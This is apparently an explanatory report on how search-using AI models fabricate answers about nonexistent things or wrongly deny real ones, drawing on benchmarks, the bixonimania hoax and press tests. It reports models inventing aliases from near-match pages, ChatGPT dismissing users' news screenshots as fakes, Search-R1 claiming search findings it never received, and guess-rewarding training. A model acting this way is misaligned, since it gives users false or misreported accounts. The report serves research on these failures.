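If a word occurs nowhere in the collection, f is zero for every passage, so the word has no effect on the ranking. In an invented name, that may be the word that distinguishes the thing from others. For example, if a wiki never uses the word "sulfur", a search for "Sulfur Cube" ranks its passages by "cube" alone.

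The question about the Sulfur Cube, the creature that Mojang added to Minecraft after the wiki copy ends, shows how this can play out. It opens with a player who is flying with Elytra (a pair of wings) and wants to boost their speed with a firework rocket. Only then does it ask for the creature's "distinct archetypes". Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every matching word adds 5 points and that the old wiki uses neither "sulfur" nor "archetypes":

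| Query | Passage on flying with rockets | Passage on Magma Cubes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole question, including the scene | 30 (flying, Elytra, boost, speed, firework, rocket) | 5 (cube) |
| "Sulfur Cube archetypes" | 0 | 5 (cube) |

The scores are made up, but the pattern fits GPT-OSS 120B's results. The model abstained after one search that used the whole question as the query, and answered from the Magma Cube page when it could write its own queries.

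The other half of the search compares meanings. An embedding model converts the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, q and p, and the search measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

An embedding model turns even a name absent from its training data into a list of numbers, based on the parts of the name and the words around it. The numbers for "copper horse armor" will probably be close to those for "iron horse armor", since the two phrases differ only in the metal. Thakur and colleagues note that word matching picks up exact item names that an embedding may not distinguish from similar ones.

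Their results are consistent with this. Across 12 models, mean abstention was 59.4% with word matching alone and 52.2% with matching by meaning alone, and every model abstained less often when matching was by meaning. The gap was largest for GLM-4.5-Air, which abstained 60.3% of the time with word matching and 45.7% with matching by meaning. But matching by meaning also raised mean accuracy on the answerable questions from about 66% to 71%, so few developers would want to give it up.

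The search always returns its closest matches, even when the thing does not exist. A low score for the top match might be the only hint that the thing is missing, but a badly worded query about a real thing can also produce a low score.

### How the neighbor's properties end up in the answer

The Magma Cube page had a list of types, which seemed to be the information requested. GPT-OSS linked the list to the question by making up "Sulfur Cube" as an alias for the Magma Cube.

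An invented alias is especially hard to catch. A player who looks up the Magma Cube will find that it comes in the three sizes the model gave, and may take that as confirmation. Qwen3 32B's reply about copper horse armor was also wrong, but it named golden horse armor as a different item, so the user could see that one item had been substituted for another.

Sometimes the swap involves a real thing with the same name. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini where the Star of Bethlehem is located. From memory, the model replied that it is not a physical star anyone can locate in the sky today and that its nature is uncertain. After one search, it pointed to a silver star in the Church of the Nativity, which marks the traditional site of Jesus's birth. A tourist might well have meant that star, but the model left out the uncertainty it had included in its answer from memory.

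Tolerating near matches also makes search useful. Someone who types "Magna Cube" wants the Magma Cube and would be annoyed to hear that no such creature exists. The search tool cannot distinguish a misspelled real name from a correctly spelled invented one, so the model has to do it. A reply that it found nothing called a Sulfur Cube, but did find a Magma Cube, would help both a user who got the name wrong and one who asked about something that doesn't exist.

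When a real thing is too new for the sources to cover, a model can give the right answer by assuming it works like a similar, older thing. Thakur and colleagues kept questions such as whether a new copper tool accepts an enchantment that the iron version already accepts. A model that assumes the same rule applies to copper may be correct, although nothing in its sources establishes this. An invented tool accepts no enchantments, so the same assumption can only produce a fabrication.

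The Sulfur Cube case suggests that a focused query is riskier than a vague one, because it finds something more similar to the thing that doesn't exist. The wider evidence is mixed. When another model added three short queries about the question itself, mean abstention fell from 54.7% to 52.5%, as expected if focused queries are riskier. But when the researchers removed the opening scenes, abstention rose. That also shortened the question, which may have made the unfamiliar name easier for the model to notice.

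### Sayings that nobody says

In April 2025, people discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, would explain sayings they had just made up. In the best-known example, the summary treated "You can't lick a badger twice" as an idiom meaning that you can't trick the same person twice. Google explained that, for nonsensical searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited material available.

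That is a fair description of near-match retrieval, although a model hardly needs a search to interpret a phrase like this. The interpretation is reasonable, and someone who coined the saying might mean exactly that. The error was presenting the phrase as an established expression, which someone learning English could have repeated in good faith.

The badger saying no longer works as a test, because so many articles have discussed the mistake that a search for the phrase now finds pages explaining that it is invented. A tester would need newly invented sayings to find out whether AI Overviews still makes this mistake. The test should also include obscure real ones, such as regional proverbs, to catch a system that calls every unfamiliar saying fake.

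### What models do when the results contain a warning

Some searches do return a page that shows why a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues examined how often this happened and how models responded. They had GPT-4o-mini, one of the tested models, label the documents that the models had retrieved. A document was "negative" if it gave a reason not to answer, for instance by contradicting the premise or stating that a fact is unknown. They grouped the unanswerable questions by the mix of documents each model had found. The means below are calculated from the paper's results for six models.

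| Negative documents among those retrieved | Lowest abstention rate | Highest abstention rate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 19.6% | 17.4% |
| Some, but no more than half | 36.0% | 57.1% | 50.3% |
| More than half, but not all | 72.4% | 83.9% | 76.2% |
| All | 89.4% | 98.6% | 92.4% |

Abstention rose at every step for all six models. If these figures reflect cause and effect, models are quite good at heeding warnings, and their main problem is that searches rarely return one. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions were negative, depending on the model.

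Searching more did not fix this. The models retrieved about 2 to 2.5 times as many documents for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, but most of the extra documents contained no warning. The documents came from the paper's default source, a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so the proportions could be quite different on the live web.

The pattern in the table may not be purely cause and effect, because the researchers did not assign documents to questions at random. A widely known falsehood is more likely to have a page that corrects it, and a model is also more likely to recognize it from memory, so the model might have rejected the premise whatever the search returned.

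The mix of questions probably matters too. Models seldom abstained on questions that leave out necessary context, even without search, and hardly any page could warn that a question does this. If many of these questions fall in the top row, part of that row's low rate is unrelated to the documents.

The paper also describes the remaining documents as "positive", meaning they support an answer. But the labeling prompt covered only whether a document gave a reason to abstain, and it included an instruction to disregard relevance. An unrelated page would therefore have received the same label as a misleading one. The 16% to 20% is better understood as the abstention rate when no search result gave the model a reason to abstain.

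It is also unclear how many questions each row contains. One column in the paper supposedly gives each group's share of the questions, but its figures add up to about 200% for each model. The figures are close to 0, 33, 67 and 100, and each search returned three documents, so they are more likely to be the average percentage of negative documents in each group.

In a small experiment that offers some evidence about cause, the researchers added ten artificial documents per question to the collection, explaining why the information was unavailable. Mean abstention rose from 50.2% to 53.8%, much less than one might expect from the table. The researchers suggest that the new documents often ranked too low for the models to see, or that ordinary pages outnumbered them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a warning affects a model that reads it.

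### Why so few pages deny that something exists

Xie and colleagues attribute the shortage to the fact that people mostly write down what they know, not what they don't. Nonexistent things are also too numerous for anyone to publish a page about each one. For example, if a list has 1,000 real two-word names and no word repeats, pairing every first word with every second word gives 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 combinations, of which 999,000 are not on the list.

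People write pages saying that something does not exist when others have a reason to believe it does. The Minecraft wiki has sections on jokes, April Fools' features, removed creatures and features that the developer never implemented. Thakur and colleagues deleted these sections from their copy, so their models could find fewer written denials than a player searching the live wiki could.

A search is most likely to find a denial when the nonexistent thing is already famous. Fact-checkers had covered the false news stories in NPR's test, but no one had fact-checked the Storyhouse bookstore when HalluLens made it up. A model that searched for the bookstore then would have gotten results like those in the table's top row, with no warning that it didn't exist.

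### A disease invented to fill the gap

In 2018, Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, both then at Microsoft, used "data void" to mean a search term with few relevant results, none at all, or only deeply problematic ones. Data voids are easy to exploit because whoever publishes first supplies most of what a search will return. One kind they describe is a newly coined term whose creators publish content about it before anyone else thinks to search for it.

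In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, with symptoms of sore eyes and discolored eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, she had been teaching students about language models and wanted a clear example of how information passes through them.

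The team published two blog posts, the first on 16 March 2024, and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review), dated 26 April and 6 May.

The researchers left many clues that the work was fake. At least one paper includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The acknowledgements list a colleague aboard the Starship Enterprise and funding from the "Galactic Triad". The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, not eye medicine.

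Chatbots still described the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light exposure. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

A person who opened either preprint would probably have realized it was fake, but a search tool may pass only part of a page to the model. DECLINECRAFT, for instance, cuts pages into passages of at most 1,500 characters. A passage about eyelid symptoms can easily leave out the funding statement that contains the joke. Nobody has established that this happened here, and the chatbots may have had the jokes in their input and ignored them.

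### Search, training or a guess from the name

The chatbots' earliest answers about the hoax more likely came from web search than from training data. They appeared within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers normally finish collecting a model's training data months before releasing the model. For most of that April, the team's blog was the only source, since the first preprint did not appear until the 26th. Smithsonian magazine, however, presents the hoax mainly as a lesson about the internet text that models learn from.

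Some of the answers may not have depended on the hoax pages. A model can describe an invented disease from its name alone, as many did with the invented medicines and bacteria in HalluLens. Copilot could have made up its "intriguing and relatively rare condition" without the pages. Gemini's answer is better evidence that the pages had an effect, because it mentioned blue light, which the disease's name does not suggest.

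Smithsonian magazine reports that chatbots named bixonimania in answers to some people who had asked only about discolored eyelids and blue light. No model would produce that word by chance, so it must have come from the team's material, through search or training.

Later answers could have come from either web search or training data. ChatGPT could still suggest the condition in 2025, when the blog posts and preprints had been online long enough to enter the training data of newer models. Asking the same model with search switched off could have separated the two sources. As a control, asking about a second invented disease with no web pages would have shown how often the chatbots fabricate a disease from a name alone.

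The published answers are also selected examples, with no count of how many times people asked or how often a chatbot expressed doubt. The hoax shows that a few pages can be enough to get an invented disease into a chatbot's answers, but it can't be used to estimate a fabrication rate.

### What changed after the hoax came out

The journal Nature reported the hoax on 7 April 2026, and several AI systems then began to give corrected answers. The preprint server has removed both papers. The disease has an encyclopedia entry that describes it as fake, so a search for its name now finds an explicit denial, which almost no invented thing has.

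In terms of Xie and colleagues' table, bixonimania has moved from the top row toward the bottom. That is good for anyone who asks about it today, but a correct answer no longer demonstrates much skill, because a chatbot could get bixonimania right and still describe the next invented disease as real. Removing the pages would not have been enough by itself. It would have reopened the data void, and any model that had learned about the disease in training could have kept describing it, with no correction online for a search to find.

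This took two years, and during that time the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published a paper on dark skin around the eyes that cited one of the preprints. The journal retracted it on 30 March 2026, about a week before Nature's report. Until the retraction, a search could have turned up that paper, which seemed to support the existence of the fake disease and was written by people with no part in the hoax.

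### When an invented reference gets a record of its own

References that a chatbot makes up can get onto the web in a similar way, without anyone intending it. An author copies a made-up reference into a paper, and the publisher puts the paper's reference list online. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other works' references, and marks them "[CITATION]". The nonexistent paper can then have an entry, a citation count and a list of real papers that cite it.

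A person or assistant searching for the nonexistent paper's title now finds matches on several sites. These may all come from a single chatbot reply, even though they look like independent confirmation. If ten authors copy the reference from one another, they add matches but no new evidence that the paper exists. The paper itself is not among the matches, but a model that reads only titles and short extracts may miss this.

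HalluHard, by Fan and colleagues, tests whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. An assistant could have passed both tests by accurately citing the bixonimania preprints. They were real documents, available online, that described a nonexistent disease.

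## When an empty search justifies saying that something does not exist

When an assistant searches for a name and recognizes that none of the results are about that thing, it can report that it found nothing, or go further and tell the user that the thing does not exist. Researchers disagree about which it should do.

### Two rules for the same evidence

Thakur and colleagues want the assistant to say when its sources don't mention something, since the thing may be newer than the sources. They also count a denial made without enough knowledge as a mistake, "even if it happens to be correct". By that standard, an assistant would be making a mistake if it denied that an "obsidian saddle" exists only because an old copy of the wiki doesn't mention one, even though the denial is true.

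Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Evidence*, take almost the opposite view. They tested research agents, which search the web at length before writing an answer, and expect a good agent to be able to "confidently prove non-existence". In one task, the researchers ask an agent to explain the core arguments of a report they made up and attributed to a respected institution, such as a Goldman Sachs report on "Quantum Encryption in Modern Agricultural Irrigation". The agent should search broadly, find no trace of the report, and deduce that it doesn't exist.

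The argument for this deduction comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. One of its main results, the Yoneda lemma, says roughly that an object's relations to all other objects determine what it is. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to the web, where the objects are pages and documents, and a relation is a link or a piece of supporting evidence. They write Hom(X, Y) for the set of relations from X to Y. If the search finds no relations to or from the report X, so that

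Hom(X, Y) = ∅

then the agent should conclude that there is no X.

The agent sees only the pages it retrieves, so it can establish only that none of them is related to the report. To conclude that the report does not exist, it must also assume that its search would have found any related page on the web, and that every real report has a related page there. The second assumption can fail even for a famous institution, because banks send some of their research only to clients.

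### How much an empty search proves

Both assumptions are about coverage, the probability that the search would have found the thing if it existed. Call this c. Two other probabilities matter. One is p, the probability before the search that the thing exists. The other is f, the probability of a spurious hit, meaning that the search seems to find the thing although it doesn't exist. A near match or a hoax page can cause one. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability in light of new evidence, then gives:

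P(does not exist, given that the search found nothing) = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c)]

The term (1 − p)(1 − f) covers cases where the thing doesn't exist and the search finds nothing, while p(1 − c) covers cases where it exists but the search misses it.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of 1,000 names are real (p = 0.5) and that f = 0.1. Of the 500 invented names, 450 produce an empty search. If coverage is 0.95, the search also misses 25 of the 500 real things, so 450 of the 475 empty searches, or about 0.95, are for things that do not exist. If coverage is only 0.3, the search misses 350 real things, and the proportion falls to 450 of 800, or about 0.56. The assistant sees the same empty search in both cases, but that result comes close to justifying a denial only when coverage is 0.95.

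Coverage is zero for copper horse armor in the old wiki. The formula then gives 450 of 950, or about 0.47, so the empty search makes nonexistence slightly less likely than before. This happens because spurious hits removed 50 of the invented names from the empty group, while all the real things stayed in it. An empty search is evidence of nonexistence only if coverage (c) is greater than the rate of spurious hits (f).

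Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of examples. Thakur and colleagues base their unanswerable questions on material added to the wiki after their copy was made, so coverage for those questions is zero by design. Liu and colleagues have their agents search the live web about a famous institution, and reason as if coverage were close to 1. Each rule suits its own test, but neither will work well as a general rule for an assistant, because users ask both kinds of question and the assistant has to work out which kind it has been asked.

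The prior probability can matter as much as coverage. If p, the prior probability that the thing exists, is 0.9, an empty search with coverage of 0.95 leaves only a two-in-three chance that it doesn't exist. A player who has copper horse armor on screen starts with a high prior like this. A question about an item is also some evidence that the item exists, but that evidence is weaker for journal titles and court cases because chatbots now supply so many false ones.

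The more harm a wrongful denial would do, the surer the assistant should be before it says that something does not exist. The threshold for guessing under a penalty, k/(1 + k), applies here too. If a wrongful denial does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, compared with saying "I found nothing", then k is 9 and the assistant should deny only when it is more than 90% sure.

### Why repeating the search adds little

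An assistant that finds nothing can reword the query and try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of finding something that exists, five attempts would all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Attempts on the same source tend to fail for the same reason, so they would all miss it more often than that. For example, if nobody has ever put a village shop on the web, every wording of the query will miss it.

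To separate the two kinds of failure, let s be the share of real things that the source doesn't contain at all, and m the probability that a single query misses a thing that the source does contain. If the queries fail independently apart from the gap in the source, coverage after n queries is:

c = (1 − s)(1 − mⁿ)

Suppose s is 0.6 and m is 0.25. One query gives a coverage of 0.30, two give 0.375, and five give almost 0.40, but no number of queries can raise it above 0.40. With p and f as before, the probability of nonexistence rises from 0.56 after one query to at most 0.60. This overstates the benefit of extra queries, because each one can also return a spurious hit, like the Magma Cube page that GPT-OSS found when it kept searching for the Sulfur Cube.

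A second source helps more if its gaps are different from the first's. A local business directory may list shops that have no website, but another search engine that indexes the same pages will mostly miss the same shops.

### Registers, news and village shops

Some sources are complete enough for absence to settle the question. In 1978, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described the closed-world assumption, a rule for treating a database as if it were complete. If the database D doesn't contain or imply a simple statement A, the rule infers that A is false:

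if D does not imply A, then conclude not-A

Under the closed-world assumption, a fact missing from a source is taken to be false. People read an airline timetable this way. If it shows no noon flight to Lyon, they conclude that the airline has none. This is equivalent to setting c to 1 in the formula, which makes nonexistence certain whatever p was. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown.

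Reiter also showed that the rule can contradict a source that contains either-or statements. If a guidebook says that one of two villages has a shop but doesn't say which, applying the rule to each village separately leads to the conclusion that neither has one. Web pages contain plenty of incomplete statements like this.

For news, people rely on a looser form of the same reasoning, which the philosopher Sanford Goldberg analyzed in "If that were true I would have heard about it by now" (2011). Someone who has heard nothing about the death of a head of state can reasonably infer that it hasn't happened, but only if other people would have found out and reliably reported it by now, and the person would probably have come across their reports. An assistant depends on its search tool to find such reports, so it would also need to know how recently the tool's index was updated.

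The next table applies the formula to five cases, all with p = 0.5 and f = 0.1. The coverage figures are illustrative guesses.

| Subject of the question | Source | Coverage | Probability that it does not exist, after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited company | The complete official register | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A famous event from last year | News archives | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| A village shop | The web | 0.50 | 0.64 |
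| An unpublished novel | The web | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| A product announced today | A search index from yesterday | 0 | 0.47 |

Limited companies are the clearest case, because they do not legally exist until they are registered. The assistant still has to search for variant spellings, and a business may trade under a name other than its registered one, so it is safer to say "no company is registered under that name" than "there is no such business".

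A famous event meets Goldberg's conditions once a year has passed, but a village shop doesn't, because reporters have no reason to write about it. Test designers face this problem too. Bang and colleagues searched the web to confirm that the businesses they had invented for HalluLens did not exist, but the search could have missed a real shop with the same name.

For the unpublished novel, the search is almost useless, and the assistant would do better to suggest an archive or the author's estate. For the product announced today, an empty result from the same query could justify a denial next week, once reporters have had time to write about any real announcement and the search engine has indexed the new pages.

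### Made-up reports, with and without search

The results from Liu and colleagues come close to the comparison missing from the other studies, which is how models handle invented names with and without web search. They tested five models that answered from memory, five with search, and six deep research products. GPT-5 graded the replies first, and human experts then reviewed the grades. The table gives the share of made-up reports that each system handled correctly. (The paper's summary chart lists several systems' scores under the wrong type of task, so these figures come from its task-by-task results.)

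| Family | From memory | With search | Deep research product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 95.7% | 52.2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5 / OpenAI | 60.9% | 13.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet (4.5 from memory, 4.6 with search) | 47.8% | 47.8% | not tested |
| Doubao | 34.8% | 4.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Perplexity | not tested | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Grok | not tested | not tested | 82.6% |
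| Mean | 53.9% | 33.9% | 31.9% |

Qwen, GPT-5 and Doubao all did much worse with search. The percentages fit a set of 23 questions, so Qwen fell from 22 correct to 12 and GPT-5 from 14 to 3. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large. However, the researchers tested these three models from memory through a developer interface and with search through the companies' web products, which may have run different versions of the models or given them different instructions. Grok's result also shows that a product can search at length and still reject most made-up reports.

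Qwen got the best score on a task about reasoning from an empty search, but it did no searching. It must have rejected the reports for some other reason, probably because they sounded absurd. If the probability p that a report exists is 0.02 before any search, the probability that it doesn't exist is already 0.98, and an empty search with coverage of 0.3 barely raises it. The inference would matter for a plausible title, such as a Goldman Sachs report on copper prices. The task also contains no real but obscure reports, so a system that denied the existence of everything would get a perfect score.

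One of the replies printed in the paper has the same weakness. The model was asked to summarize 2025 draft guidance on valuing generative AI assets from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules. It couldn't search, and replied that, based on its internal knowledge, the FASB had issued no guidance with that title. The denial was probably correct, but a model can't know from memory what the board has published since its training data ended. The FASB publishes its drafts for public comment, so a search of its website could have justified the same reply.

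Search did better in another of the paper's tasks, where a section was missing from a real document. The systems were asked to compare the wording of a passage in the annual reports of two Chinese battery makers, CATL and EVE Energy, but at most one of the reports contained the passage. The mean score was 2% from memory, 22% with search and 28% for the deep research products. Judging by the scores, the task appears to have had only ten questions, but the results fit the idea that retrieval helps when it gives the model a text to check.

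A third task asked for the same figure from several companies' reports, some of which left it out, and every system scored zero. This kind of absence should be the easiest to establish, because a reader can check the whole document. But the scoring was all or nothing, so a system could also have failed by not finding one of the reports or by misreading a figure that was there. We therefore can't tell from the zeros how often systems made up the missing figures.

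### Denying code that exists

A search can also lead an assistant to deny that something real exists, even when the source is complete. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 720 questions about 15 Python software projects. Each model searched the code in two ways. In the first, it searched an index of the code by meaning and received up to ten passages at a time. In the second, a planning agent sent a helper agent to search the files for exact text and report back.

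The researchers classified the replies that a judging model had marked as failures. "Premise denial", a claim that the requested code does not exist, accounted for 94 of the 631 failures with the index (14.9%) and 84 of the 990 failures with the helper agent (8.5%).

These shares of failures make the index look worse than it was, mostly because it failed less often overall. Each method produced about 2,880 replies, and denials made up 3.3% of all replies with the index and 2.9% with the helper agent. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers didn't classify replies that the judge had marked as partly correct.

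A rate of 3% is low, but a code project is about as close to a closed world as an assistant is likely to encounter, because all the files are there and none is newer than the question. The assistant can still miss code if it searches for the wrong words. For example, a search for "validator" may miss a class called SchemaChecker. The most common problem with the index was that the model never found the right code, despite an average of 12.6 tool calls per question. A model like this may search a complete source many times and still have little basis for saying that something does not exist.

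In the second method, the planning agent couldn't see 68.8% of the tool calls, because the helper returned only a condensed result. If that result is "no such class", the planning agent can't tell whether the helper searched for one word or twenty.

### Denying an event eight hours old

The best-known wrongful denials of 2026 concerned the US attack on Venezuela in the early hours of 3 January, in which US forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, WIRED asked several assistants a little before 9 am US Eastern time why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. That was about eight hours after the first explosions in Caracas. The table follows Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026).

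| Assistant (free version) | Reply | Evidence that it searched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Up-to-date answer | Used its web search tool |
| Gemini | Confirmed the attack | Cited 15 sources |
| ChatGPT | Denied the invasion and the capture | None reported |
| Perplexity | Denied the invasion and the capture | A search product, but the account doesn't say what it retrieved |

In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." The reply attributed the user's supposed confusion to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". According to Rzeczpospolita, ChatGPT 5.1 has a knowledge cut-off of 30 September 2024, so its training data did not cover that morning's events. By Goldberg's standard, there had not been time for reporters' coverage to enter the training data, but it was already on the web, where Gemini found it.

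Perplexity replied that credible reports did not support the premise and that Maduro was still president in late 2025. Information from late 2025 can't rule out an event in January 2026. The reply would have been accurate if it had only stated what the sources showed up to that date.

Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports that ChatGPT continued its denials for much of the day and dismissed users' screenshots of the news as fakes. The newspaper suggests that the free version may skip searches to save time, but gives no direct evidence. It also mentions rules that make assistants doubt sensitive political claims, to avoid spreading hoaxes.

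That caution is useful in other cases. In NPR's test, all six chatbots rightly rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery. The question about Maduro has the same form and sounds no more plausible. Only current evidence can show which premise is true, so an assistant that can search should do so before denying that a recent event happened.

Chatbots were denying fresh news before these products existed. The Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* reports that in the hour after Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race in July 2024, almost all the chatbots in a press test either declined to answer or said that he hadn't withdrawn. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) points out that today's assistants can in theory answer questions about the news as it happens, but that their developers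 may not have optimized them for it. The press tests consist of a few prompts each, so they can't show how often such denials occur.

### What a negative report should contain

An assistant that finds nothing should say where it looked, what it looked for, how completely the source covers things of that kind, and how recent the source is, so that the reader can judge how much the empty search proves. For copper horse armor, it could write: "I searched a copy of the Minecraft wiki from 31 March 2025 for copper horse armor. It lists leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor but not copper. The wiki is usually thorough about items in the game, but this copy would not include anything added since."

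The same information can support a denial when it comes from a better source: "The official register, updated this morning, lists no current or dissolved company with that name or a similar spelling. No such company is registered."

Software can record some of this automatically. Liu and colleagues built a "tracked search" tool that saves every query to a file, along with the time, the extracts returned and the web addresses. Such a log would let a planning agent check what its helper had searched for. But the log can't show what the source leaves out, and because a search run today may use last month's index, the time of the search doesn't establish the date of the source.

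To estimate a search's coverage, an assistant could search the same source for comparable things that are known to exist. Before denying that a village has a certain shop, it could look up ten known shops in nearby villages. If the search finds only three, coverage is probably poor. If it finds all ten, coverage is probably good, but it could still be as low as 0.74. A search with that coverage would find all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The known shops also need to be as obscure as the one in question. If the assistant picks them from a tourist website, they will be easier to find than most, and the estimate will be too high.

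## Ways to make a searching model say it found nothing, and what they cost

An assistant can report that a search found nothing only if it detects the failure, and most search tools don't signal one. The problem may therefore be in the tool, and a developer might fix it by having the tool return a one-line message when a search fails. But if the model would answer regardless of what the tool returned, the developer has to change the model's instructions or training instead.

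### A search tool that reports failure

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what models do when the search tool reports a failure. The tool searched 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, not the live web. The study used 557 questions from two existing tests: 257 that people had typed into Google and 300 that need facts from more than one article.

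Each model answered every question twice, once with the full collection and once with a filter that hid the articles containing the answer (about 30 passages per question) and any other passage that contained the answer's wording. The researchers checked all 266,969 passages that the models received with the filter on and none contained the answer, so a correct answer could come only from memory.

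With the filter on, the tool either returned its closest passages as usual or replaced them with a message. The explanatory message read "No reliable results were found for this query" and added that the index might lack the information. The researchers knew which articles they had hidden, so the message never appeared by mistake. They used the models as released and did not tell them in advance that the tool could report a failure.

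The table gives results with the filter on, averaged over the two sets of questions. "Instruction" means the tool worked as usual, but the prompt included an instruction to answer "unknown" if the results contained no evidence. Search-R1 is a small open model trained to search.

| Model | Abstained, usual tool | Abstained, instruction | Abstained, message | Wrong, usual tool | Wrong, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
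| Qwen3 8B | 13.8% | 18.6% | 94.0% | 81.7% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 31.4% | 42.3% | 99.8% | 62.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.2% | 36.1% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.6% | 14.0% | 2.8% | 41.4% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 20.7% | 3.7% | 51.3% | 46.7% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | not tested | 0.8% | 95.6% | 93.8% |

For the first three models combined, the message raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. These models can say that a search failed, but they seldom recognize the failure when the search returns irrelevant passages. With the usual tool, 65% of the wrong answers across all the models copied words from one of those passages.

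The researchers also varied what the tool returned. These are the averages for the same three models:

| What the tool returned | Abstained |
|---|---|
| The usual passages | 24.4% |
| A low-confidence warning, then the usual passages | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A short code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and the explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

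(The paper's text says that some of these averages cover only two models, but they match its results for all three.)

Most of the effect came from removing the passages, since an empty list with no explanation worked almost as well as the explanatory message. A warning had little effect if the passages were left in. The advice mattered most for Haiku, whose abstention rate on the Google questions rose from 34.2% with the explanation alone to 69.6% with the advice added.

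In this test, the researchers hid only real facts and did not ask about invented things. If they had asked about an invented bookstore, a message that nothing turned up would have been just as accurate, and a model that heeded it would probably have answered "unknown". As in DECLINECRAFT, the prompt also supplied the wording for a refusal, which may have made abstaining easier.

### Models that answer anyway

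The message had little effect on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Their average abstention rate rose from 1.4% to 3.2%, and they mostly answered from memory. With the message, they were right in 39% of cases and wrong in about 43%. Most of the remaining cases were Sonnet runs that ended without a final answer.

The true error rate is probably lower than 43%. A program marked an answer correct only if it contained an accepted wording, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if it was phrased differently. The paper therefore treats its error rates as upper limits.

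Abstaining is therefore not always better. Someone who wants to know who wrote a song is better off with a correct answer from memory than with "unknown". The models also did not violate their prompt by answering from memory. It told them to use the search tool and to reply "unknown" if they could not answer the question, and a model with the answer in memory can answer it.

Adding the instruction about evidence made these two models abstain more, which reduced correct answers as well as wrong ones. Opus gave about 4 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 16 points fewer correct ones, so it lost roughly four correct answers for each error it avoided. Sonnet did better, with 6 points fewer wrong answers and 3 points fewer correct ones. The models would avoid much of this loss if they gave the remembered answer and also said that the search had found nothing.

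The results don't show how these models would treat an invented name. With no correct memory to draw on, they might abstain, or they might guess as they did in the 43% of cases they got wrong.

Search-R1 has a more serious problem, because it reports findings it never received. It did this in its written reasoning in 72% of its wrong runs after such messages. After four messages in a row and nothing else from the tool, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius," which is true in *Hamlet* but did not come from a search. It also searched more when it received the message, averaging 4.6 searches instead of 2.9 on the Google questions, and then answered anyway.

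Search-R1 probably learned this behavior in training. Its developers rewarded only answers that matched the expected text, which encourages guessing. *EchoSpec* (2026) repeated this training with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the model's abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

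Other developers use similar rewards. *SIGHT* (2026), another method for training search models, rewards a correct answer, adds a small bonus if the model searched, and gives partial credit for finding the right evidence, but it gives no reward for reporting that a search found nothing.

### Detecting a failed search

A real search tool doesn't know which answers are missing, so it needs a way to detect that a search has failed. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors, each of which replaced the passages with the explanatory message when it judged that a search had failed:

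- A statistical model looks only at the search scores, such as the gap between the best match and the rest.
- A reranker reads the query and each passage together and rates how well they match. The researchers ran it with a strict and a looser limit on false alarms.
- A language model acts as a judge, discards every passage that could not support an answer, and reports a failure if none is left.

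The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B, again averaged over the two sets of questions. A question counts as flagged if the model received the message at least once.

| Detector | Flagged, answer hidden | Flagged by mistake, answer available | Abstained, answer hidden | Accuracy, answer available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 13.8% | 29.8% |
| Search scores | 26.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 29.7% |
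| Reranker, strict | 32.5% | 5.2% | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Reranker, looser | 53.7% | 9.8% | 45.1% | 30.2% |
| Language-model judge | 66.1% | 31.4% | 55.4% | 28.7% |
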